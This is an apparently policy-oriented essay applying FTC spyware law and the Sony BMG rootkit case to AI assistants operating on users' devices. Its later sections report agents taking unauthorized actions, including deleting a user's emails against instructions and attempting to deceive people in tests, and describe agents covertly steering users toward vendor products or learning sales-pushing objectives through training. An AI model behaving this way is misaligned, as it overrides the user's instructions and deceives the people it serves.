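# Lessons from spyware and rootkit enforcement for AI assistants that serve their vendor over the user

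## Spyware, consumer protection law and AI assistants on a user's device

Spyware is software that collects information from a computer, or takes control of it, without meaningful consent from the user. It became a common consumer problem in the United States in the early 2000s, and some of the best-known examples came from ordinary companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, began bringing spyware cases in 2004. By June 2008 it had brought eleven, according to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission* (2008), testimony to a Senate committee. With no federal spyware statute, it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce.

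Questions about spyware law have returned now that several companies supply AI assistants that read a user's screen, open files and operate websites in the user's name. These vendors' interests may differ from the user's, as those of advertising software makers did. How far the older law applies to AI assistants depends on what exactly was wrong with spyware, which was hard to define even at the time.

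### Spyware, adware and rootkits

Until 1999, "spyware" meant small cameras and similar monitoring equipment. That year the security firm Zone Labs used the word for software in a press release, and the new meaning spread. The FTC held a workshop on spyware in April 2004. The staff report that followed, *Monitoring Software on Your PC* (2005), gives a working definition of spyware as software that helps gather information about a person or organization without their knowledge and may send it to someone else without consent, or that takes control of a computer without the user's knowledge.

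Participants accepted this as a starting point but disagreed about most other questions. They were divided over whether a line in the license agreement, the long text a user must accept before installing a program, was enough to show consent to extra software. They also disagreed over whether software has to monitor anyone to count as spyware, and how much harm it has to do. Adware, which displays advertising and often comes bundled with a free program, fell both inside and outside the definition, because some adware tracks the websites a person visits in order to choose the ads and some only shows ads.

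Nearly all the panelists feared that a law that defined spyware would also cover harmless products such as parental controls. Several preferred to prohibit particular unfair or deceptive practices instead. The FTC took this approach in its cases, so Section 5 can apply to an AI assistant's vendor without proof that the assistant is spyware.

A rootkit hides chosen files, programs or network connections on a computer. When a user opens a folder, or a security scanner checks which programs are running, the operating system supplies the list. A rootkit intercepts the request and removes those items from the list. MITRE's *Rootkit* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes this as a way for adversaries to hide malware. The technique works equally well for a vendor that wants to hide its own product.

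Legitimate companies may want their software to be hard to find or remove, mostly because it earns or protects money only while it stays on the machine. Adware pays for programs that people get for free, so every removal reduces revenue. One adware company, Zango, displayed over 6.9 billion pop-up ads. Copy protection stops working once the customer deletes it, and the FTC's *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment* alleges that the record company shipped music CDs whose copy-protection software hid itself from Windows. Neither motive requires any wish to harm the user. *On the Download?*, guidance by Fair, an FTC attorney, accordingly told reputable marketers to draw lessons from the spyware cases for their own products.

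### The deception and unfairness tests

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a letter to a House committee. The first is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. A representation can be implied. For example, a company that sells a product implies that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. An omission counts when the missing information would have kept a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading people, but vendors have no general duty to reveal everything customers might like to know.

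The FTC then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the practice. Selling Danish pastry made elsewhere is not deceptive just because someone might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice. Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline.

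The last element is materiality, which means the matter must be likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it has found information about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost to be material. Whom an assistant works for is arguably part of its purpose. The FTC (2016) restated the three elements in a policy statement on disguised advertising, so the test has been stable for decades.

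The FTC alleged, for example, that MaxTheater and Trustsoft, two sellers of bogus anti-spyware programs, falsely told people that their computers had spyware, offered a free scan that flagged harmless software, and then charged $30 to $40 for the fix. An ordinary computer owner could reasonably believe the false claim, and it led people to pay.

Unfairness does not depend on what the seller said. Under the policy of the FTC (1980), a practice is unfair if it causes an injury that

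- is substantial,
- is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and
- is one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small harm to many people can qualify, while offense or distress ordinarily does not. When weighing benefits, the FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. It expects consumers to avoid injury by comparing products and rejecting bad ones, and it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to doing so. The FTC conceded that consumers could in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring independent experts to test every product in advance, but noted that this may be too expensive for individuals. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI models, since expert testing may be the only way to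 discover some of what they do.

The agency's example was a furnace company whose servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to put them back together until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The owners lost money, the tactic had no evident benefit for anyone but the seller, and the owners could not shop around while their furnaces were in pieces.

Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. According to an FTC speech, Congress had reason to want a limit because the agency had used unfairness in the 1970s to act against whatever it perceived as violations of public policy. A single complaint can allege both deception and unfairness, as the one against Sony BMG did.

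### Consent orders and class actions

The FTC's spyware cases mostly ended in settlements. In a consent order, a company accepts terms that bind it for years, without a finding that it broke the law, and it risks penalties if it later violates them. Zango gave up $3 million under such an order, and DirectRevenue, another adware company, gave up $1.5 million. Both also had to provide an easily found way to uninstall any adware they installed in future. A consent order is weak precedent because no court rules on the facts. It shows what the FTC believed to be unlawful and what one company was willing to accept.

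Users can also sue. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone whom the same conduct affected in the same way. This suits software cases, where each user may have lost only a few dollars and nobody would hire a lawyer over it alone. Someone has to notice the harm first, and a judge has to certify the group as a class and approve any settlement.

### What an assistant can reach on a device

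A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes an agent that searches booking sites, compares prices with what the user is willing to pay, and completes the purchase with stored payment details.

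Agents of this kind reached ordinary desktops in 2026. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced in November that Google's Gemini app for the Mac can navigate applications and websites on the user's behalf. The app works across files, desktop programs and websites in a background window and is available to paying subscribers, according to *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026). GitHub gave its Copilot assistant similar abilities in October, in a public preview for macOS and Windows (GitHub, 2026). Copilot can click, type, scroll, drag and read what an application displays. On a Mac it needs the Accessibility permission, which lets one program operate others, and the Screen Recording permission, which lets it see what is on the display. It asks before controlling an application, unless the user has chosen to always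 allow that application.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork has comparable reach. Anthropic advises users to keep files such as financial documents away from it and to choose carefully which signed-in websites it works in. Claude asks for approval before it uses each application, and some applications are off-limits by default. Once approved, it clicks and types directly on the screen, without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools. Anthropic also trains the model to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but concedes that these safeguards are not perfect.

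After a user logs in to a website, the browser keeps the session open, so whatever operates the browser can use the account without seeing the password. In other cases the user hands over their credentials. Either way, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, the bank or shop sees the user and not the agent. Material also leaves the device. Cowork fetches local files through an application on the user's computer, while Anthropic runs the code for the task on its own servers.

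Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) compares the access and control that AI assistants need to those of an operating system. An ordinary app asks for specific data, such as location for a navigation app. An assistant becomes more useful the more data it can access, so its developer always has a reason to ask for more and to interrupt the user less. The advocacy group warned that assistants could become the next generation of spyware. Its main example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds. After a public outcry, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and encrypted the stored data.

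The warning has some basis. The 2026 products gather information, send it elsewhere and take control of the computer, all of which appear in the FTC staff's working definition of spyware. They differ from spyware in that the user knows about this and has agreed to it, so the distinction depends almost entirely on what the user knew. A permission prompt covers only which application the agent may operate, not whose interests the agent will serve while operating it.

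### Four ways to serve the vendor over the user

Vendors' software can work against its user in four ways, and they differ in the evidence they leave.

| Practice | What it means | Where evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden installation | The vendor puts software on the device without telling the user | Files, settings and running programs |
| Obstructed removal | The vendor makes the software hard to find, disable or delete | Missing uninstallers, misleading names, altered system functions |
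| Undisclosed data flow | Information leaves for a recipient or purpose that the vendor did not make clear | Network traffic |
| Undisclosed objective | An aim that users would not expect, and that nobody clearly told them about, shapes what the software recommends or does | Possibly nowhere on the device |

The FTC had firm principles on installing and removing software. A consumer's computer belongs to the consumer, who decides what goes on it, and a consumer who does not want a program should be able to remove it. A third principle is that a disclosure buried in a license agreement does not correct a misleading impression. This principle is also relevant to an AI assistant's data flows and objectives.

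Hidden files can be hard to find, but they remain on the device. Even a rootkit has to tamper with the system to hide files from its listings, and MITRE tells defenders to look for signs of that tampering, such as anomalous drivers, concealed services and changes to the components that start the machine. Data that leaves a device crosses a network where someone can record the connection. That record reveals less about a cloud-based assistant, because traffic to the vendor is normal and usually encrypted. It would show that data left the device, but not what the vendor did with it.

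An undisclosed objective may leave fewer traces on a device than spyware does. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a software travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. A neutral version of the agent could have the same files, permissions, working uninstaller and server connections. The two versions differ in which hotel they book, and any single booking has an innocent explanation.

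The preference could be in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. An engineer cannot read an aim from these numbers as one reads code, so a copy of the weights on the user's own disk would not reveal it. The preference could also be in written instructions that the vendor's server adds to each request. Or the model could be neutral but choose from a list of hotels that a ranking system on the server has already sorted in favor of paying partners.

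That vendors could steer users does not mean they do. In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues point to Alexa for Shopping, an agent that Amazon introduced in May 2026 and that draws on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships play a part. Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but this example does not establish that it does so. Genasci Smith and colleagues still think the risk is serious enough to justify a legal duty of loyalty to users.

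### Objectives that nobody chose

Earning hotel commissions is an aim that someone at the vendor chose, but training can also produce an aim that nobody there chose or even knows about. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs score well on a measure that only approximates what they want. If a vendor wants its shopping agent to satisfy customers and treats a completed purchase as a sign of satisfaction, the agent may learn to close sales, including sales that leave the customer worse off. The vendor profits, yet no contract, instruction or internal message records a decision to push products on people.

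Some departures from a user's wishes are not evidence of either kind of aim. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it only to recommend deletions and wait for approval. A failure to follow instructions is enough to explain this, and the deletions benefited nobody. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. These results show that agents do things nobody asked for, but they don't show that agents favor their vendors.

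Whether a vendor chose an assistant's objective or it emerged by accident affects the legal remedy more than the violation. The FTC told the Senate in 2008 that it need not show knowledge or intent to stop a practice under Section 5, but that it must prove knowledge wherever it seeks civil penalties. So an order to stop could in principle cover an accidental objective, while a fine would be harder to obtain. A vendor also cannot disclose an objective it has not discovered. The FTC's wording on deception may matter here, because the agency presumes that an omission is material where the seller knew, "or should have known," that an ordinary consumer would need the information. How much testing a vendor must do before it "should have known" what its model had learned is unsettled. An accidental objective can also become a chosen one if the vendor discovers it after release and keeps it because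 it is profitable.

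## Hidden installation and obstructed removal: the Sony BMG rootkit

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. One of the programs contained a rootkit. The case combined hidden installation, obstructed removal and an undisclosed data flow. Independent researchers analyzed the software, so the technical facts do not depend only on regulators' allegations.

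Sony BMG licensed the software from two smaller companies. XCP ("extended copy protection") came from First 4 Internet in Britain, and MediaMax came from SunnComm in Arizona. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Sony BMG sold about 3 million CDs with XCP, 8.4 million with MediaMax 3.0 and 5.7 million with MediaMax 5.0. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance* (2006), a settlement with 39 states and the District of Columbia, gives higher figures of about 5 million, 10.3 million and 6.9 million, respectively, because it counts discs distributed. Neither set of figures shows how many computers received the software, which did nothing when people played the discs on a stereo.

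### Why a music CD contained software

A music CD has to play in ordinary CD players, so a record company cannot encrypt the music without making the disc useless to most customers. Felten and Halderman explain in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that effective protection therefore needs software on the computer that interferes when other programs try to read the disc. XCP replaced the music with random noise, and MediaMax made it sound as if the disc had bad scratches. To listen on a computer, buyers had to use player software that came on the disc. This software typically let them make three copies and did not support the iPod, by far the most popular portable player at the time.

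Buyers had no reason to want this software, so its makers had to find a way to install it and then keep people from removing it. Spyware makers face the same two problems. Felten and Halderman think this is why two rival companies independently arrived at spyware methods.

*Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by Halderman and Felten, also gives a business reason. Software from one disc controlled every other disc with the same protection, so each computer that had it made the technology more attractive to other record labels. A start-up with little reputation to lose had more reason than Sony BMG to push the software onto computers and accept security risks. Sony BMG could have insisted on better behavior only if it understood what it had licensed, which Halderman and Felten thought unlikely. A company that builds its assistant on another firm's AI model may be in a similar position.

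### What the discs installed

Both programs relied on autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program from a disc as soon as the user inserts it. Users could easily defeat the protection by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc, which prevented autorun.

On an XCP disc, autorun started an installer that displayed a license agreement. Meanwhile, the installer checked whether any of nearly 200 copying applications were running. If it found one, it prompted the user to close it and ejected the disc if the application was still open after 30 seconds. If the user declined the agreement, the installer ejected the disc without installing the software. If the user accepted, it installed both the copy protection and the rootkit. In the agreement, Sony BMG asked for consent to "a small proprietary software program" that would protect the audio files on the CD. Felten and Halderman argue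 that this description hardly covers a rootkit, a connection to outside servers, or software that also restricts other XCP discs.

MediaMax installed software before the user had accepted or refused the license agreement. To block copying while the agreement was on the screen, it installed and started a driver, a component that normally lets the operating system work with hardware. Version 5.0 also copied 13 files, totaling 15.8 megabytes, according to the states' settlement. These files stayed on the computers of users who refused the agreement, without their knowledge. The driver stopped when they shut down the computer, but if they later inserted a MediaMax disc again, the installer could set it to start every time Windows did. Halderman and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm intended this last step or had failed to test for it, but they had no doubt that installing software despite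 a refusal was deliberate.

MediaMax 5.0 also had a serious security flaw, known as a privilege escalation vulnerability. Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of the security firm iSEC Partners found that the installer let any user of a computer change the files in the MediaMax folder. On a shared computer, someone with a restricted account could replace the player with malicious code. The player needed extensive privileges to run, so the next person to play a protected disc would give the malicious code almost complete control of the machine. Correcting the folder's permissions helped only temporarily, because MediaMax reset them whenever its software started from a disc.

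Halderman and Felten found a version of the attack that worked even if nobody had accepted the license agreement. When a user inserted a disc, the installer checked the version of a MediaMax file already on the computer, and the check ran any code that an attacker had put in that file. People who had refused the software could therefore be vulnerable and have no reason to suspect it.

On all XCP discs and some MediaMax 5.0 discs, the player also contacted a server if the computer was online. It sent a numerical key for the album and an IP address, which identifies a computer or its internet provider's server. The server recorded the date and time and could send back pictures of the artist and promotional messages. SunnComm meanwhile assured visitors to its website that it never collected information about them or their computers, according to the *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement* from the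 Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued Sony BMG.

| | XCP | MediaMax 3.0 | MediaMax 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs sold | About 3 million | 8.4 million | 5.7 million |
| Software remained after a refusal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rootkit | Yes | No | No |
| Known security flaw | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uninstaller on the disc | No | No | No |
| Player contacted a server | Yes | Not alleged | On some discs |

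### How XCP hid its files

A Windows program that lists files or running programs gets its information from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows keeps a table of each kernel function's location in memory. XCP's rootkit, a driver named Aries.sys, changed entries in this table to point to its own code. When a program requested a list, the rootkit removed every item whose name began with `$sys$`. This hid XCP's own components, whose names had that prefix. The rootkit gave the full list to programs with such names, so XCP's components could still find one another.

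The rootkit hid any file whose name began with `$sys$`, whether or not it belonged to XCP, so malware could become invisible by using such a name. This helped attackers because installing a rootkit on Windows requires high privileges that a malicious program may not have. With XCP installed, a program without those privileges could hide even from an administrator and from security software. Halderman and Felten cite two Trojan horses (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones) that had already exploited this. The rootkit also checked requests for errors less carefully than Windows did, so an ordinary program could crash the computer with a faulty request.

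### Russinovich's discovery

Mark Russinovich, an expert on the inner workings of Windows, found the rootkit by accident in October 2005 while testing RootkitRevealer, a detector he had written with a colleague. RootkitRevealer compares the files Windows lists with those it finds by reading the disk directly, and reports any that Windows left out. On one of his own computers, it reported a hidden directory, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. Russinovich described his investigation in a blog post on October 31, and Hettinga (2005) forwarded the full text to a mailing list that day as *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*.

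Russinovich first looked for what started the rootkit at boot, but his usual tools found nothing. He then used a debugger to examine the table of kernel functions. Every entry should have pointed to a location inside the kernel, but several pointed to a driver named Aries.sys. The rootkit left the hidden directory out of listings but didn't block access to it, so he could enter it by typing its name at a command prompt. He disassembled the driver and saw that it hid everything with the `$sys$` prefix. To confirm this, he named a copy of Notepad `$sys$notepad.exe` and watched it disappear.

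After he removed the cloak and restarted the computer, he could read the company name First 4 Internet in the files. An article he found online linked the company to Sony and other record labels. He then remembered a CD he had bought recently, *Get Right with the Man* by the Van Zant brothers, which would play only in its own player.

When he played the CD, one of the formerly hidden programs used more of the processor. It ran in the background under the name "Plug and Play Device Manager," which sounds like part of Windows. He confirmed that it was communicating with the CD's player. After he closed the player, the program continued to use one or two percent of the processor because it inspected the running programs every two seconds.

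Removing the software was harder than finding it. It did not appear in Add or Remove Programs, the Windows list for uninstalling software, and Russinovich found no uninstaller on the disc or on First 4 Internet's website. When he deleted the drivers by hand, his CD drive stopped working. XCP had placed its drivers between Windows and the drive, and Windows does not start a device if one of its registered drivers is missing. To repair this, he had to delete settings that even his administrator account could not change. He warned that most people who found and deleted the hidden files would cripple their computers.

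Consumers were poorly placed to protect themselves. Russinovich needed a rootkit detector, a debugger and a good knowledge of Windows. Security companies gave little help at first. Schneier (2005), in *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, praised only F-Secure and Sysinternals, where Russinovich worked, and complained that Microsoft waited until November 13 to announce that its tools would remove the rootkit. FitzGerald (2005), in *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far*, wrote on a security mailing list that some people had known of the rootkit for about a week but had been "honour bound" not to publish.

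### The faulty uninstallers

Sony BMG initially denied that the rootkit was malicious or compromised security. Thomas Hesse, the head of its global digital business, told National Public Radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care. In November the company recalled the XCP discs, but Texas investigators could still buy affected CDs in Austin on November 20, and about 3 million XCP discs had not been returned by the end of 2006.

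People who already had XCP on their computers needed an uninstaller, which Sony BMG made hard to get. Halderman and Felten report that a user had to fill out an online form with personal information, wait days for an email, complete another form and install more software, then wait days again for an email with a link. The uninstaller worked only for a limited time and only on the computer used to submit the second form. Anyone who later inserted another XCP disc and reinstalled the software had to start over. Halderman and Felten could explain this process only as a way of discouraging removal.

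After complaints, the company promised uninstallers without these restrictions. Both vendors used ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install and then operate. XCP's control downloaded and ran an uninstaller from an address that the web page supplied, without checking the address or the download. The control stayed on the computer afterward, so any malicious website could use it to download and run harmful code. Halderman and Felten demonstrated this by building a web page that ran a harmless program without any security warning. The MediaMax uninstaller had the same flaw.

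The removal process installed XCP's control partway through, so some users were vulnerable without having removed anything. Sony BMG's first patch for the permissions flaw in MediaMax was also faulty, because it ran the same version check as the installer and could trigger the attack it was supposed to prevent.

Halderman and Felten trace these errors to the vendors' choice not to offer an ordinary downloadable uninstaller, which would have avoided the ActiveX flaw. They suspect the vendors wanted to be able to change or cancel the uninstaller later, to protect their presence on people's computers. Sony BMG did not offer safe uninstallers for both programs until December 8, more than five weeks after Russinovich's post.

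### The four counts

The FTC announced a proposed settlement in January 2007 and issued its complaint and final order on June 28. It alleged two deceptive practices and two unfair ones. Sony BMG admitted only the facts that gave the agency jurisdiction.

The first deception count concerned limits on use. The FTC argued that by selling the discs, Sony BMG implied that people could use them on a computer as they commonly use CDs, to listen to music, copy it for themselves and transfer it to portable players. The company did not adequately disclose that the discs would install software, limit direct copies to three, and allow direct transfers only to devices that used secure Windows formats or Sony's ATRAC format. Many of the packages carried some notice, but Halderman and Felten found that it was generally in tiny print and confusing language, and did not explain that software would run as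 soon as the buyer inserted the disc. The standard for clear and prominent disclosure is disputed, but this notice was unlikely to meet it.

The FTC also alleged that Sony BMG deceived buyers about the data its player sent. The company implied that they could listen to the music on their computers, but did not tell them that doing so would transmit an IP address and an album key and bring back promotional messages. According to the states' settlement, an outside consultant's audit had confirmed that nobody was using this function to collect personal information or monitor listening habits, but the FTC still described it as monitoring. The count applied whether or not Sony BMG built profiles of its customers, because it concerned the failure to disclose the connection and its use for promotion.

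In an unfairness count, the FTC alleged that Sony BMG had installed XCP and MediaMax 5.0 without adequate notice and consent and had exposed people to security risks. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the FTC explained that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury because they did not know about the software or its harmful effects. It also asserted, without much explanation, that no benefit outweighed the harm. The technical evidence supports this claim. The software could not stop online piracy, because a single unprotected copy of a song is enough to supply a file-sharing network, and it gave buyers nothing they wanted.

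The remaining unfairness count, which also covered MediaMax 3.0, concerned how hard the software was to find and remove. The FTC said it was hard to find because it was missing from Add or Remove Programs, XCP's background service had a misleading name, and XCP used a rootkit. The software was hard to remove because the discs had no uninstaller, and until December 2005 users had to submit a form and wait for an email to get one. The FTC alleged that users bore substantial costs in finding the software, removing it and stopping its effects, including CD drives that stopped working when people removed XCP by hand.

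### What the FTC ordered

In its *Decision and Order*, the FTC addressed the missing information mainly by requiring disclosure. Packages had to state that a disc would install software, how many copies it allowed and which devices it supported. Before installing copy protection, Sony BMG had to show the same information on the screen and have the buyer click a button that clearly activated the installation. If a disc would not play on a computer without the software, both the package and the screen had to say so clearly.

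Sony BMG also had to notify buyers on screen and get their agreement before a disc sent any information about them, their computers or their use of the disc over the internet. For connected discs made before the order became final, the company could not use the data for marketing and had to destroy it within three days of receiving it.

The FTC barred Sony BMG from using copy protection that prevented people from readily finding or removing it, for example by hiding files, giving them random or misleading names, or misrepresenting what they did. The company also had to provide a reasonable and effective uninstaller for any future copy protection. The uninstaller could leave behind a record of how many copies the user had made, but only if Sony BMG had disclosed this in advance and the record did not affect the computer's operation.

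The company had to keep exchanging discs and offering free uninstallers for existing customers, and to pay up to $150 to repair computers that people had damaged while trying to remove XCP. The order contained no fine. It runs until at least June 28, 2027, although much of it had no practical effect once Sony BMG stopped putting copy protection on CDs sold in the United States.

### The class settlement and the states

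Private plaintiffs had obtained relief a year earlier, in May 2006, when a federal judge in New York approved a nationwide class settlement. Buyers of XCP discs could get a replacement without copy protection, plus either $7.50 and one album download or three album downloads, as Digital Trends' *Sony CD Copy Protection Case Settled* reported. Buyers of MediaMax discs could get downloads. Sony BMG also had to stop making discs with either program, drop several restrictive license terms and complete a detailed security review before using other copy protection, according to Crabtree's *Sony BMG settles CD root-kit class-action suits* (2006).

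The class benefits gave people the music they had expected to buy but did not cover the cost of repairing a computer. The EFF's *State AGs Reach Settlement Sony BMG Rootkit Debacle* (2006) credited the state attorneys general with adding compensation for repairs and extending the class benefits by six months.

Texas was the first state to act, filing suit on November 21, 2005, three weeks after Russinovich's post. The suit was the first under the state's new Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act and sought $100,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Abbott Brings First Enforcement Action In Nation Against Sony BMG* (2005). The state alleged that the company had secretly installed files that people could not detect or remove, and that XCP remained active even when nobody was using its player. The EFF reported that Texas later added MediaMax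 to the suit, along with claims under its deceptive trade practices law, because MediaMax installed files even when people rejected the license agreement.

The spyware statute let Texas sue directly over hidden software, whereas the FTC had only Section 5. The final payment was much smaller than the original demand suggested. Texas and California each received $750,000 in penalties and costs, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software* (2006). Texas's share equaled the amount it had requested for seven and a half violations.

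California relied on its laws against false advertising, unfair competition and unauthorized access to computers. The computer access claim treated the installation as a kind of intrusion. The state filed its complaint and settlement on the same day, so no judge ruled on that theory in a contested case. In some respects the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006) went further than the FTC's later order. The judgment required the user's permission each time a copy-protected disc connected to the internet, and it required an independent reviewer to check that any license agreement was easy to understand.

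The other states settled for $4.25 million, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Settlement Over Hidden Software CDs* (2006). People whose CD drives had stopped working could claim $25, or up to $175 with proof of higher repair costs. Sony BMG had to have independent security professionals assess its practices every year for five years. Its license agreements could no longer forbid customers to delete its copy-protection files, nor could they allow the company to cancel the licenses of customers who went bankrupt.

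These states and California also defined hiding more precisely than the FTC did. A file counted as hidden if a user without special knowledge could not find it by the ordinary means the operating system provides. This included files visible only from the command prompt, which closed a loophole, since Russinovich had opened XCP's hidden directory that way.

### Hiding as a separate wrong

The removal count in the Sony BMG complaint suggests that a better label on the package would not have solved the problem. The count did not allege a lack of consent, and it applied even to people who had accepted the license agreement. It also included MediaMax 3.0, which had no rootkit and no reported security flaw. In the complaint, the effort and expense of finding and removing unwanted software were enough to make the practice unfair.

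The FTC's explanation is less clear. Its analysis for the public said the removal count concerned software that made computers insecure, and mentioned only XCP and MediaMax 5.0. In the press release, *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras likewise condemned "installations of secret software that create security risks". But the complaint is the formal charge, and the order supports the broader reading. Under the order, Sony BMG could limit copying or collect data if it told people and obtained their agreement, but the ban on hiding had no such exception, so the company could not make a rootkit acceptable by disclosing it.

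Sony BMG's motives mattered little to the FTC's case. The FTC did not allege that the company knew about the security flaws or intended to harm anyone, and it did not excuse Sony BMG because other companies had written the software. It also did not object to software that put a record label's interests ahead of its customers'. XCP and MediaMax were designed to limit copying, and the order allowed Sony BMG to keep limiting it openly. The states expressly took no position on whether such limits were proper, and Russinovich himself supported the industry's right to prevent illegal copying.

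For AI assistants, the case is therefore a strong practical precedent against concealed components and missing uninstallers, but a much weaker one against favoring the vendor. A company that installs its assistant openly and lets people delete it would avoid the conduct in both unfairness counts. If the assistant then steered users toward the company's own products, the deception counts would be the closer comparison. They would support requiring the company to disclose the steering, but not requiring it to stop.

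## Spyware statutes and AI components installed without asking

The spyware statute that Texas used against Sony BMG was a new kind of law. Utah passed the first such statute in early 2004, and California followed within months. Their legislatures had to decide whether to ban a type of software or a type of behavior. That choice affects how the laws apply to Claude Desktop and Google Chrome. In 2026, a privacy researcher reported that each had put files for AI features on his computer without asking.

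### Utah's ban and the WhenU lawsuit

Utah's Spyware Control Act defined its target mainly by how the software worked. In *Transcript of Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (Edelman, 2004), a plain-text copy by the state's expert witness, the judge who reviewed the act described three main provisions. The act banned installing, without consent, "context based" programs, which detect what a person is doing on the computer and send that information elsewhere. It also banned pop-up ads triggered by such detection if they covered any part of what the person was viewing, even if the person had agreed to them. Finally, it set a procedure companies had to follow for a user's consent to count.

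WhenU, an adware company in New York, sued to block Utah's anti-spyware act. It gave away games and screen savers that came with a program called SaveNow. According to The Vindicator's *N.Y. company seeks block of Utah's anti-spyware law*, SaveNow tracked people's browsing and matched it to advertisers, so someone on a travel site might see a pop-up for rental cars. WhenU argued that only the federal government could regulate internet advertising. Its expert claimed that software distributors "cannot reliably determine" where their users live (*WhenU.com, Inc., v. The State of Utah*, a collection of the case documents, Edelman 2004). If so, a company might have to follow Utah's rules everywhere. The expert also listed other programs that he thought the act would prohibit.

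Judge Joseph Fratto Jr. suspended the whole act on June 22, 2004, until the court could decide the case. He thought WhenU was unlikely to defeat the ban on installing software without consent, but that its Commerce Clause challenge to the pop-up ban and the consent procedure would probably succeed. That clause of the US Constitution limits how far states can regulate interstate trade. He suspended the whole act because he could not separate the provisions clearly enough to suspend only some of them.

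This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and the judge barely explained why the provisions differed. Still, it suggested that a state's ban on unauthorized installation was more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on a form of advertising or a rule prescribing the steps for obtaining consent. Utah amended the act the next year. *Spyware Control Act Revisions* (Utah Legislature, 2005) prohibited only certain uses of pop-up ads, but it also covered advertisers who bought unlawful ads with actual notice of the violation.

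### California's list of banned acts

California's Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act does not define spyware. The text in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) instead lists things that nobody may use software to do on a consumer's computer. Several are illegal only if the company uses "intentionally deceptive means," including

- changing the browser's home page or bookmarks,
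- recording everything the user types and sending it to someone else,
- making software reinstall itself after the user has properly removed it, and
- disabling security software.

Other acts are illegal even without such means if the company acts knowingly or willfully. For example, it may not use someone's computer to send viruses, or offer a button to decline an installation that will go ahead anyway. The last ban closely fits MediaMax, although California sued Sony BMG under other laws.

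The act applies to anyone who is not an "authorized user" of the computer, and a company does not become an authorized user merely because the owner accepted its license agreement.

The requirement of intentional deception is much harder to meet. An intentional false statement about something material can satisfy it. So can a failure to give any notice of an installation, but only if the failure was intentional, material and meant to deceive the consumer. A company that installs something silently because prompts annoy people could therefore escape this part of the act. Internet News' *A Hobbled Anti-Spyware Law* called the law toothless and this standard for prosecution too high. The FTC, by contrast, can stop a deceptive practice under Section 5 without proving intent.

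A list of banned acts can also become outdated. A version of the California Legislature's *SB 1436* stated an intent to revise the law as technology and business practices changed. The section banning reinstallation was still in California's code in January 2025, according to FindLaw (2025).

Congress never passed a spyware law. The House approved the SPY Act in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The bill would have banned a list of deceptive practices and required notice and consent before software collected personal information. The House also approved the I-SPY Act, which would have created criminal penalties for some uses of spyware. The Senate passed neither bill. Companies such as WhenU had a reason to support federal legislation, since one national law would have spared them different rules in each state. WhenU's chief executive said the company supported such a law, according to ClickZ's *WhenU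 Wins Injunction Against Utah Spyware Law*.

### The Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition

Security companies could not wait for Congress, because their products had to decide every day which programs to flag. In 2005 the Anti-Spyware Coalition, a group of software companies, security firms and consumer organizations, wrote a shared definition. The draft, which CITP Blog's *What is Spyware?* quoted, covered technologies "implemented in ways that impair users' control" over three things:

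- material changes that affect their experience, privacy or security,
- the use of their system's resources, including which programs are on the computer, and
- the collection, use and distribution of their personal information.

The final definition, which The Register (2005) reported in October, also covered technologies deployed "without appropriate user consent." A program could therefore qualify because of how it was installed, even if the user could easily control it afterward. The definition applied to "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies," so a program could meet it without being spyware in the narrow sense.

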